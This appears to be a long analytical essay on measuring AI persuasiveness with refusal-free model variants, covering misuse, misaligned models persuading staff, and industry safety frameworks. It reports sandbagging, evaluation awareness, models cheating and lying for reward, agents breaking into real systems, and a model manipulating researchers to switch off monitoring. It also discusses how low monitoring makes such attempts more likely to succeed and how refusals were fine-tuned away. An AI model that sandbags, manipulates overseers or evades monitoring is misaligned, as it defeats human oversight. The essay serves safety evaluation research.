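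Training against manipulation could even make matters worse. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. If the same holds for persuasion, penalising manipulation might produce a model that manipulates less or one whose manipulation is harder to spot, and a count of refusals would not distinguish the two.

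### Arguing that the model is unable

If a company can't rely on a model's disposition to behave safely, it can try to show that the model would fail if it attempted something dangerous. Dassanayake and colleagues define an inability argument as the claim that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and nothing else stood in its way. Refusals can't support such an argument, because a refusal is one of the things standing in the way. The researchers therefore ask testers to go beyond the default model, whose failure to manipulate anyone may only show that its safety training worked.

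The three proposed ways of going further (a refusal-free version, more training, or jailbreaks and careful prompting) are presented without a ranking, but some are better than others for testing a misaligned model. A failed jailbreak does not show what the model could do by itself, and a successful one may weaken the model's arguments. A refusal-free version avoids both problems. Further training does more, since it may bring out skill the model does not usually use.

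Their example standard, 99 percent confidence in a success rate below 0.1 percent on each task, is very demanding. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99 percent confident that *p* is below 0.001, a tester who sees no successes needs

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.01,

which means at least 4,603 attempts. A single success raises the number to about 6,600. These are attempts at one task, and Dassanayake and colleagues want results from a wide range of realistic settings and people. They also hold that realistic manipulation tests need human participants. If each attempt needs a new person, the 76,977 people who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments would have been enough for sixteen tasks.

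A company could hardly find that many AI researchers to test its model on. It could have another model play the person, as Kowal and colleagues did, and run 5,000 attempts in a day or so. But then the 99 percent confidence would apply only to the simulated person, and running more attempts wouldn't show how closely the simulation resembles a real researcher.

Even a model that met the standard might not be safe. If it made 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, it would succeed at least once with a probability of about 63 percent. What prevents this is that failed attempts attract attention. Suppose each failure carries a probability *q* that the staff notice and shut the model down. The chance that the model succeeds before that happens is

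*p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.05, this comes to about 2 percent. If nobody ever notices a failed attempt, it rises to 100 percent, given enough time. So whether a success rate of 0.1 percent is low enough depends heavily on how often failed attempts are noticed. For comparison, Dassanayake and colleagues give a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies out its own weights as an example of a risk a company might accept. The 0.1 percent is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower, but a test of this size could not show that.

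Testers can also argue inability indirectly, by showing that a model lacks an ability it would need for a serious attempt at manipulation. This is cheaper than testing manipulation directly because it requires few or no human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues name three candidate abilities: understanding its own situation, long-term planning, and working out what other people believe and feel. They consider these tests weaker evidence than direct ones, since a model may succeed by a method the list doesn't cover, or make up for weak planning with a sharp sense of what people feel.

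In July 2025, leading models could still be described as poor long-term planners that struggled with subtle emotions. A year later, the Mythos 5 agent that targeted the open-source project failed, but not because it lacked a plan. A company would find it hard to make the indirect argument about a model from late 2026.

### A model that does badly on purpose

A propagandist testing a model before a campaign wants to see its best work, and so does a red team standing in for the propagandist. With a misaligned model, the tester can't assume that the model is trying, because a low score may be in its interest. This problem, at least in this form, is specific to misalignment, and it is the greatest threat to arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm.

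*Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, by Kumari, reports two broad reasons Anthropic gives for why a model might sandbag. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might want to improve its chances of being deployed or reduce the monitoring it faces. The first reason is benign and probably the more common one in a persuasion test. For example, a model told to argue only one side of a political question may tone the argument down because one-sidedness seems dishonest to it. The score is too low in both cases, but only a model sandbagging for the second reason poses the danger the test is supposed to rule out.

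Dassanayake and colleagues add that sandbagging is an especially acute problem for manipulation tests, because deceiving evaluators is itself a form of manipulation. A model that is good at hacking may still be bad at hiding that skill from testers. But persuading people and fooling testers draw on overlapping skills, so the most manipulative models are also likely to be the best at appearing harmless.

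A model can sandbag selectively only if it notices that it is being tested. The standard persuasion experiment would be easy to recognise, since few people outside research ask a model to be as persuasive as it can about a listed political statement and then talk to it for nine minutes. Models also seem to be getting better at recognising tests. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. Kumari notes that Anthropic has said its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Neither finding comes from an experiment on persuasion, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but testers can no longer assume that a model doesn't know it is being tested.

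To look for sandbagging and refusals in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, covering both partly trained versions and the finished model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this relies on the model announcing its intentions in its visible reasoning. As he describes it, Anthropic thinks a model would be unlikely to sandbag regularly without ever saying so. He expects that to stop being true just when it matters most. His doubt seems well founded for persuasion, because a model can make a dull argument without any planning, while solving a chemistry problem wrongly on purpose may take some.

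Dassanayake and colleagues describe three other checks, and warn that none of them is reliable yet. One is to vary the setting and the signs of monitoring, then see whether the model does better when it seems to be unobserved. Another is to add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should make an honest model gradually worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the skill. The noise check would be harder to use in persuasion research, because each level of noise would need a new group of participants, and the improvement might be too small to detect unless the groups were large.

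The remaining check makes it hard for the model to underperform consistently. The tester makes it produce varied answers, so it has to underperform in all of them to hide its ability. One of Hackenburg and colleagues' methods happens to work similarly, because a second model picks the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies. If a sandbagging model slips and argues well in one reply out of ten, the chance that at least one of twelve replies is good is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. Picking the best reply would therefore recover much of the hidden skill if the second model can recognize a persuasive reply, but it would recover none if the first model never slips.

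An instruction to try harder works only if the model follows it. Training that rewards persuasion changes the model's parameters, so each good argument the model produces makes the next one more likely, whatever the model would prefer. But if the model argues badly every time, there is nothing to reward. Testers can instead train it on persuasive conversations written by people or other models. If its score then rises sharply after a few examples, the model probably had the skill already. A slow rise over thousands of examples may mean that it was learning something new, in which case the result no longer describes the model that the company is about to use.

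### Colleagues instead of strangers

If a bound on misuse rests on attackers failing to get past the safeguards, it does not bound what a misaligned model could do. A team of contractors serving as Clymer's bounding adversary might try for months without getting one manipulative message out of a model. That would be good evidence that the marketing firm is unlikely to succeed, but it would provide no evidence about how well the model would argue if it chose to.

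An experiment on a refusal-free model gives a more useful bound because it measures the model's skill, but only its skill at changing the opinions of paid strangers. A misaligned model inside a company would be better placed to persuade people in some ways and worse in others.

| | Standard experiment | Misaligned model in a company | Likely error in the test's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | One conversation of a few minutes | Months of daily work together | Too low |
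| Knowledge of the person | Little beyond what they say in the conversation | Work history, habits, worries | Too low |
| Standing | An unknown chatbot | A colleague with a record of being right | Too low |
| Secrecy | None needed | The person and the monitors must not notice | Too high |
| Feedback | Researchers measure every change of opinion | The model sees few results and can't practise openly | Too high |
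| Target | Members of the public | Specialists who know about the risk | Unclear |

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that the model's advantages are considerable. It doesn't tire, so it can try to persuade many employees over a long time. It picks up personal information during ordinary work, and they cite research suggesting that such information makes persuasion more effective. AI companies compete hard with one another, which gives the model a ready excuse for urging haste. These arguments are plausible, but the advantages haven't been measured. For example, nobody has shown how much more persuasive a year of trusted service would make a model.

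The need for secrecy limits how persuasive a misaligned model can be. Hackenburg and colleagues' models could pile up evidence for one side because the researchers had asked them to. A model that did the same whenever the topic of monitoring came up would soon look odd. It would have to keep its arguments mild and infrequent, or mix them with advice that didn't serve its aims, and both would weaken the effect. The size of this loss depends on how closely the model is watched. If employees skim its suggestions and the company's automatic monitoring is poor, the model has little need to hold back.

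The misaligned model's lack of feedback is probably as great a handicap. The firm can try fifty versions of a message, count the replies and keep the best. The model finds out whether one researcher granted one request, but seldom why. It can't rerun the experiment with the same person, and it may not get another attempt if it fails badly. However, it only has to learn what works on this researcher rather than the public, and it may learn that from months of conversation.

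Expertise could make people either harder or easier to fool. People who study misaligned models for a living should be harder to fool about them than volunteers would be. But Dassanayake and colleagues note that very technical work makes deception harder to catch, since a person may have to trust the model's claims about things they can't easily check. This applies to experts too, because someone who knows one part of a system well is still a layman in most of the others.

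The AISI incident is one of the few cases outside an experiment in which a model tried to talk a skilled person into something harmful, and the attempt failed. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose. AISI adds that several cases were close and depended on someone being alert. The incident is more informative about the lower half of the table than the upper half, because the maintainer was dealing with unknown accounts. The maintainer might have given a different answer to a model that had been fixing bugs in the project for a year.

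A refusal-free experiment with volunteers does not give an upper bound for a misaligned model without further argument. Adding a safety margin to the measured shift would help, but the unit is also wrong, because an average shift of 8 points on a political question does not translate into a chance that a particular researcher will switch off the monitoring. Testers would learn more from a smaller study in which people with relevant expertise worked for several weeks with a refusal-free model that had a concealed goal, such as getting them to approve a change they should reject. This would measure the right thing, but with dozens of participants instead of thousands, it could not come near the 0.1 percent standard.

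### How much weight a low propensity can bear

This effort may be misplaced if models hardly ever try to manipulate anyone, and there is some evidence for that view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, made after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The search found no others of similar or worse severity. In all four incidents, Claude had been wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to a critic's list that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic later told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It has since retreated from that statement.

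Finding four cases in 481 million transcripts is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The search also began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed a model nudging an employee towards a bad decision, which leaves no such signs.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is more broadly sceptical. It finds little evidence that agents in the well-known incidents of 2026 acted of their own volition, though its writers claim no expertise in AI. It also points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, which weakens the case for relying on low propensity. Even if the agent that invented false identities had no will of its own in any deep sense, a maintainer who believed it would still have approved the malicious code.

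Anthropic relies on arguments about both propensity and ability. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without detection, which would include slow manipulation of colleagues. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers newer models and divides the argument into numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and further claims concern the safeguards that would limit the harm. ITmedia reports that the company raised its overall risk rating from very low in February to low, partly because of how the models had behaved in tests.

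The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

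METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although METR says its conclusions did not change as a result. The review also concerned misalignment in general, not persuasion in particular, but it still affects how persuasion should be tested. If the main reason for thinking a model safe is that it *couldn't* do serious harm, a persuasion test has to measure what the model could do. If the test left the model's refusals in, the estimate would again depend partly on its trained behaviour. The doubts about monitoring matter as well, because the less likely staff are to notice a failed attempt, the more attempts a model can make.

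A safety argument based on a model's limited capability may also not hold for the next model. Anthropic notes, as limitations of its analysis, that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale and that models might already have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. A company that relies on a model being unable to manipulate its staff would have to demonstrate that inability again for each new model, with the refusals removed and some check that the model was trying.

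## The case for one refusal-free test that serves both

A developer that worries about both the marketing firm and the misaligned model could run a separate persuasion test for each, or it could build one refusal-free variant, measure how persuasive it is, and use that figure in both estimates. For the firm, the developer multiplies the figure by the share of requests the firm can get the ordinary model to answer. For the misaligned model, it uses the figure unadjusted, because a model acting on its own aims has no request to refuse.

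A refusal-free test is useful partly because safeguards can fail overnight, while a model's skill usually changes more slowly. Suppose the ordinary version of the invented model answers a fifth of the firm's requests and moves people by 8 points when it does. The firm can then obtain 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 points. If someone publishes a jailbreak that always works and doesn't weaken the arguments, or a thief copies the weights, the figure rises to 8. A developer that had tested the refusal-free variant would already know this, while one that had tested only the ordinary version would need a new experiment to find out.

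A developer can also use the refusal-free figure to settle some cases without studying safeguards. If the capability threshold is 10 points, the invented model stays below it even with no refusals, so the developer doesn't have to argue about how well its filters work. If the threshold is 6 points, the model exceeds it without refusals, so the developer is relying on those filters and has to test them.

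Testing the refusal-free variant is also cheaper because it takes fewer participants. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect being detected. If the ordinary model refuses 40 percent of the time, an 8-point effect falls to 4.8 points, and detecting it with the same confidence takes (8/4.8)², or about 2.8, times as many people.

### What the written rules ask for

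OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for abilities that could cause severe harm, comes close to requiring such a variant. Its tests aim to approximate everything the attacker in a given threat model could get out of a model OpenAI is about to release. Testers use the strongest settings, the best available tools, and a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which may have to be a separate variant. Their methods also depend on the attacker's likely access. For example, if OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model.

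The wording calls for negligible refusals only on the evaluations for OpenAI's "Tracked Categories", which are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A variant could therefore answer every question about pathogens and still decline to promote a conspiracy theory. Persuasion is not a category in the framework, and OpenAI deals with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The framework covers persuasion only indirectly. OpenAI is studying, without a formal threshold, whether a model could carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) the operation requires.

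The April 2025 text may not last much longer. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the European code and Californian law, and kept the April 2025 text as the foundation. By August, the company was rewriting that text, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said testers should assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights are possible, and therefore test models without safety mechanisms that could hide an ability. Testers had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. A footnote left persuasion out of the policy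 because Anthropic thought it was not yet understood well enough to make commitments about it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains that rule. It commits the company to regular risk reports with evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, but doesn't specify how to test them. Anthropic may well keep testing refusal-free variants anyway. None of the policy's thresholds concerns persuasion. Manipulation appears under misalignment, where a developer can support its case with evidence that its models lack the *propensity* to deceive or manipulate users. The same list includes tests of whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed, but no equivalent test of whether it can manipulate.

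The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that deals with the most advanced models, applies an elicitation rule to persuasion because it covers harmful manipulation. Its appendix on elicitation addresses both threat models. For misuse, the benchmark is the skills of the relevant attackers. For misalignment, testers are to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by sandbagging, but the only benchmark is state-of-the-art techniques.

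The code does not require a refusal-free variant, since evaluators get one only "as appropriate" and "if it exists". But it treats refusals as a fault in the test. Developers must give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the estimate.

| Document | Rule on elicitation | Does it cover persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Use a version with negligible refusals, and match the attacker's expected access | No, except as part of an autonomous operation |
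| Anthropic, May 2025, since replaced | Test without safety mechanisms, assuming jailbreaks and theft | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No specific rule | Only as a propensity, under misalignment |
| European Commission, July 2025 | Use state-of-the-art methods, match misusers and the expected use, and minimise deception by the model | Yes, as harmful manipulation |

So the two rules that come closest to requiring a refusal-free variant don't apply to persuasion, and the one that does apply can be met without one. The code is also voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. Among the companies, Google does have a threshold for harmful manipulation, and it assesses a model without safeguards before judging the remaining risk, which fits the single-test approach well.

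OpenAI and Anthropic both justified the refusal-free variant by pointing to misuse. Neither company's elicitation rule mentions a model that acts on its own, so a developer that fully trusted its safeguards might conclude that it could skip the variant, even though the misalignment argument would still require it. OpenAI does distinguish the two threats when it comes to safeguards. It counts resistance to jailbreaks only against malicious users, so for a misaligned model it would have to argue something else, such as that the model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously or that reliable oversight would catch it. Supporters of a single test want this structure, with one estimate of ability and a separate safety argument for each threat.

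### Skill that the variant lacks

Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to persuade. Someone with the weights could train it further, and a misaligned model might have skill that the testers never drew out, so the 8 points is not an upper bound. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation in its own tests as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, agrees that tests give a lower bound but objects that the whole point of testing is to get an upper bound.

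Supporters can reply that testing should start with the refusal-free variant. A developer has to remove the refusals before it can measure what persuasion training adds, because training can't reward arguments that the model refuses to make. The European code lists fine-tuning among its elicitation methods, so persuasion training would extend the same test. If nobody outside the company can train the model, a safety margin may be enough. For open weights and for misalignment, supporters have to concede that one test isn't enough. The developer needs a result from the refusal-free model and another after persuasion training, and the upper bound depends on the second.

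A low refusal count is also becoming a weaker sign that a model is showing its full ability. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's older practice of training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, and propose training that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe. A model trained this way might respond to a persuasion request with a mild, balanced case where an older model would have refused. Retraining that only removed refusals could leave this habit in place, and the variant would then pass OpenAI's standard while still arguing less persuasively than it could.

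A tester could check for this by running the ordinary model and the variant on harmless topics that neither refuses. If the variant is more persuasive, the ordinary model was holding back in ways that a refusal count missed. If it is less persuasive, the retraining probably damaged the variant's skill. Equal results are harder to interpret, because both versions may be holding back in the same way.

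Testers can fall short of even a strict rule. In its public record of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the policy's first year, including evaluations that lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. The omission could matter more in a persuasion test, because picking the best of several replies is close to one of the methods Hackenburg and colleagues used to make their models more persuasive.

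### Where the safeguards hold

If a model's safeguards hold, its refusal-free score overstates how much help the marketing firm can get from it. A developer judged on that score alone would also get no credit for building the safeguards.

The answer is to keep separate results for a model's ability and its safeguards. OpenAI records what a model can do in a Capabilities Report and how well the protections work in a Safeguards Report. The European code likewise requires developers to test safeguards under attack, and to test them more thoroughly the more the decision to accept the risk depends on them. If two models were equally persuasive but only one was well protected, they would have the same ability score and very different safeguard results.

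This works if crossing a threshold requires the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", does this, and a model above it can go on sale once the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If crossing the threshold meant that nobody could use the model, the charity writing an appeal would lose access because of a danger that the safeguards had already dealt with. The critics' objection therefore applies more to a badly designed threshold than to the test.

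For some models, the refusal-free figure also doesn't overstate the risk. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic warned that a company might find it difficult or impossible to pass tests of its safeguards if it released the model's weights or sold unmoderated fine-tuning to untrusted users, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

### One variant, probably two experiments

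The argument for a single test supports using the same model for both risks more strongly than it supports using the same participants. A short conversation with volunteers suits the treaty campaign, but a misaligned model would be trying to persuade colleagues over months. The developer can reuse the refusal-free variant in a study of those longer interactions, but can't reuse the 8-point result.

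Misuse and misalignment also require testing at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research only, practical work by employees, and release, with a safety review before each move. A test just before release is early enough for misuse by the marketing firm, but too late for misalignment, because employees will already have been working with the model. One test can serve both purposes only if the developer runs it before employees start to rely on the model, and repeats it if later training changes the model much.

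### Who gets to use the variant

Because companies seldom give outsiders a refusal-free variant, the public would have to take the developer's word for the results.

The European code partly fixes this. It requires developers to give independent evaluators adequate access, on the same terms as their own team. This can include access to the version with the fewest safety measures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, would commit them more firmly to giving evaluators versions with minimal safety measures for each identified risk, including harmful manipulation.

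Both documents make an exception for a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The code also lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it has looked for qualified ones and found none. To qualify, a team needs expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. A university psychology group that has run persuasion experiments for years might meet only the first condition.

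Outsiders get less under the American companies' own rules. OpenAI commits to working with third-party evaluators only on its Tracked Categories, and only where it thinks deeper testing is warranted and feasible. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to adjust safeguards for vetted partners, for purposes that could include safety testing. Its current policy also provides for outside reviewers, but they receive the risk report rather than a refusal-free model.

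Developers have a reason to be careful, since a refusal-free variant is what the marketing firm would like to steal. But the developer could run the variant on its own machines and pass messages between it and the outside team's participants, without giving the team a copy. Under the code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission, which would also help protect volunteers who have told the model about their politics or health.

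Outsiders without such an arrangement can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, or use a fine-tuning service as Kowal and colleagues did. They can then learn about the effect of refusals in general and about models a little behind the best, but they can't confirm a company's figure for its newest model. They therefore have good reason to distrust an unverified refusal-free result, though limited access is a poor reason to prefer a test that leaves the refusals in.

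### What the participants face

Refusals protect the people in the experiment as well as the public. An ordinary model might decline to tell a volunteer that a safe vaccine is dangerous, but the refusal-free variant will argue the claim as well as it can and may invent evidence. An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 80 points and left believing something harmful. The variant allows a smaller experiment, so fewer people run this risk, but each of them faces a less restrained model.

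Consent helps only partly. If researchers warn participants that an AI system will try to change their minds and may mislead them, the participants will be more guarded than the firm's real targets, and the test may underestimate the effect. If researchers hide this, they are deceiving participants about what might harm them. As a compromise, researchers can say beforehand that some of what the model tells participants may be false, without revealing which side it will argue.

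Researchers can reduce the danger by choosing topics where changing someone's mind does no harm, such as where an imaginary town should build its museum. But the ordinary model rarely refuses to argue about such topics, so researchers learn little about the subjects they built the refusal-free variant to test. People may also be easier to persuade about a museum than about immigration or vaccination, because they have no party loyalty or family history to defend.

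Fictitious choices let researchers test persuasion on more serious subjects. A participant might divide imaginary savings between two invented funds, or pick a treatment for a made-up patient, while the model pushes the worse option. This measures a decision instead of an opinion, without risking anyone's money or health. It can't show how people behave when the savings are their own. They might check the model's claims more carefully, or they might be anxious and lean on its advice. A small real stake would make the test more realistic. For example, the model could try to talk participants out of part of a bonus, which the researchers would afterwards pay in full whatever they decide.

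When a study has to use a harmful topic, *debriefing* becomes the main protection. After the last rating, the researchers explain what they told the model to do, correct its false claims, and offer to delete the person's data. A written correction may not fully work, because a false claim can keep influencing people after they learn it was false. A conversation might do better. In Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment, belief fell when GPT-4o failed to promote the theory and often argued against it. This suggests that an ordinary model could help correct false beliefs after a study, although those conversations were not debriefings. Researchers also have to reach people who quit halfway through, who may have heard only the false claims.

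Debriefing also limits what the test can measure. A propagandist cares whether the new opinion lasts until the vote, but researchers can't learn that from participants they correct after ten minutes. To find out, they would have to leave people misled for weeks. That may be acceptable in the museum case but is hard to defend in the vaccine case, so researchers probably won't measure how long the most harmful effects last.

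The problem takes a different form in a study of misalignment, because the model would spend weeks trying to persuade a few specialists. They could agree in advance that a model may try to mislead them at some point, and the change it asks them to approve could be confined to a copy of the system, where it can do no damage. If they know about the copy, they may approve things they would have stopped on the real system, which will make the model look more persuasive than it is. If they don't know, the test is more realistic, but they may spend those weeks believing that a mistake could do real harm.

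## How far refusals lower measured persuasion

Testing a refusal-free variant exposes volunteers to a less restrained model, which is easier to justify if refusals badly distort the results. Researchers can check this directly by running the same experiment on the ordinary model and on a version without refusals. Costello and colleagues did this for conspiracy theories, and the two versions of GPT-4o persuaded people about equally well. But the ordinary GPT-4o already argued for almost any conspiracy theory when asked, so there were few refusals to remove. Models refuse much more often when the subject is mass murder or child abuse, but researchers can't ethically test on volunteers how well a model argues for those, so they can only count how often it tries.

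### Counting attempts

Kowal and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to do this counting. It contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts. The harmful acts are physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual abuse of minors and torture.

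The simulated person starts with a belief of 20 or less on a 100-point scale, and the evaluator model counts a reply as an attempt if it tries to raise that belief. Conversations last three rounds, but the main results use only the first reply. When conversations ran for ten rounds, attempts became rarer as the discussion drifted, so results from the first reply probably overstate how persistently a model argues.

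Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the evaluator agreed with their majority verdict 84 percent of the time (77 percent on harmful topics). The sample left out open refusals and included unusually many borderline cases, so the evaluator probably does better on ordinary conversations. GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56 to 65 percent across five evaluators.

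The refusal rate also varied with the model that played the simulated person. GPT-4o openly refused 28 percent of the harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the person, but only 19 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Refusals therefore depend partly on what the other side writes, so a rate measured in simulated conversations may not hold with real people.

In the 2025 tests, every model argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for the controversial ones and the conspiracy theories. In a five-week course project that partly repeated the work, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models argued for 85 to 100 percent of the conspiracy theories. The models in the 2025 tests differed much more on plainly harmful acts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly every time, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in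 most.

A model's refusals in other safety tests poorly predict its refusals in persuasion tests. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with the harmful acts, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried 59% of the time. A developer who knew only the first result would wrongly expect a persuasion test on these topics to measure almost no persuasion.

### Different developers, different errors

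Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the same test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics. They also refused 15 to 20 percent of requests about conspiracy theories and weakening human control, while earlier models from the same companies had refused almost none. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, however, argued for nearly everything without a jailbreak.

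Google had already dealt with this problem once, after the researchers told the company about their earlier results. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions. The improvement did not carry over to the next model. Kowal and colleagues found that the attempt rate rose and fell across successive Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash made fewer attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, although in the previous generation the smaller model had been more compliant.

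Gemini 3 Pro's result also depended heavily on how much the model was set to reason before answering. On plainly harmful topics, it tried to persuade about 90 percent of the time with low reasoning and about 25 percent with high reasoning. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting. The wording of the instructions mattered less. Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75 percent of the time after the researchers removed a sentence saying that this was a research study and another urging the model to argue as if its life depended on it.

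Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is more reassuring. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful answers. Both results may be right, because the outside testers looked for harmful answers of any kind, whereas every conversation in the FAR.AI test begins with an instruction to persuade.

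The next table shows how these differences would affect a persuasion test on plainly harmful topics. It assumes that every model moves people by 8 points when it tries and by 0 when it doesn't, so any difference in the last column comes only from the models' willingness to try.

| Model | Share of conversations with an attempt | Effect the test would report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Under 10% | Under 0.8 points |
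| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% | 2.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 5.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-4o after retraining to remove refusals | 98% | 7.9 points |

A single test of the ordinary models would understate GPT-5.1's persuasiveness by more than 7 points. It would understate Gemini 3 Pro's by less than 1 point, or by 6 if the tester chose high reasoning. Comparing companies this way would mostly measure differences in their safety training.

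In principle, dividing the measured effect by the attempt rate would recover the 8 points in each row. But if a model tried to persuade in only 2 percent of conversations, an experiment with 1,000 people would contain about 20 attempts, too few for a useful estimate. Above some refusal rate, the tester has to stop the model from refusing in order to measure its skill.

### Removing GPT-4o's refusals

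The last row of the table comes from the retraining that Kowal and colleagues did through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Before retraining, GPT-4o's attempt rate ranged from 48 percent on mass murder to 91 percent on torture. Afterwards, it was 93 percent on mass murder and at least 99 percent on the other four kinds of harmful act. The retraining made almost no difference on harmless topics, where the model had rarely refused before.

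Retraining of this kind can damage the skill the tester wants to measure. The model learns to comply from example answers, and if a weaker model wrote them, the retrained model may also pick up their style and quality. It could then agree to argue for anything but argue too badly to show what the original model can do. The researchers changed their procedure to avoid this, and withheld some details of the procedure because it was so effective at removing safeguards.

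Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used the retrained GPT-4o in their first experiment on conspiracy theories and the ordinary GPT-4o in their second. Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it on a 100-point scale, and the researchers kept only participants whose ratings were between 25 and 75. The model then argued for or against the theory. When it argued for the theory, its instructions allowed it to make up evidence.

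| | Retrained GPT-4o | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, both directions | 1,092 | 814 |
| Attempts when told to promote the theory | 97% | 97% |
| Rise in belief | 13.6 points | 11.9 points |
| False claims when promoting the theory | 26.5% | 22.8% |
| Words written by the model per conversation | About 820 | About 1,250 |

Costello and colleagues estimated the difference in belief at 1.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 3.9. The data are compatible with no difference and with a gain of 3.9 points, which would be a third of the ordinary model's effect. Removing GPT-4o's refusals on this subject could therefore have produced a moderate gain, but the result rules out a large one.

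Both versions tried to persuade equally often, so any gain would have to come from the retraining also removing softer restraint, such as hedging. The comparison is a somewhat rough test of this, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to a version at random, and the versions wrote at different lengths. If people find long answers more convincing, the retrained model's shorter answers could have hidden a gain. But both versions made about the same number of specific, checkable claims per conversation (12.9 and 12.6), and Costello and colleagues think such claims account for most of the persuasion. So the difference in length probably matters less than it first seems.

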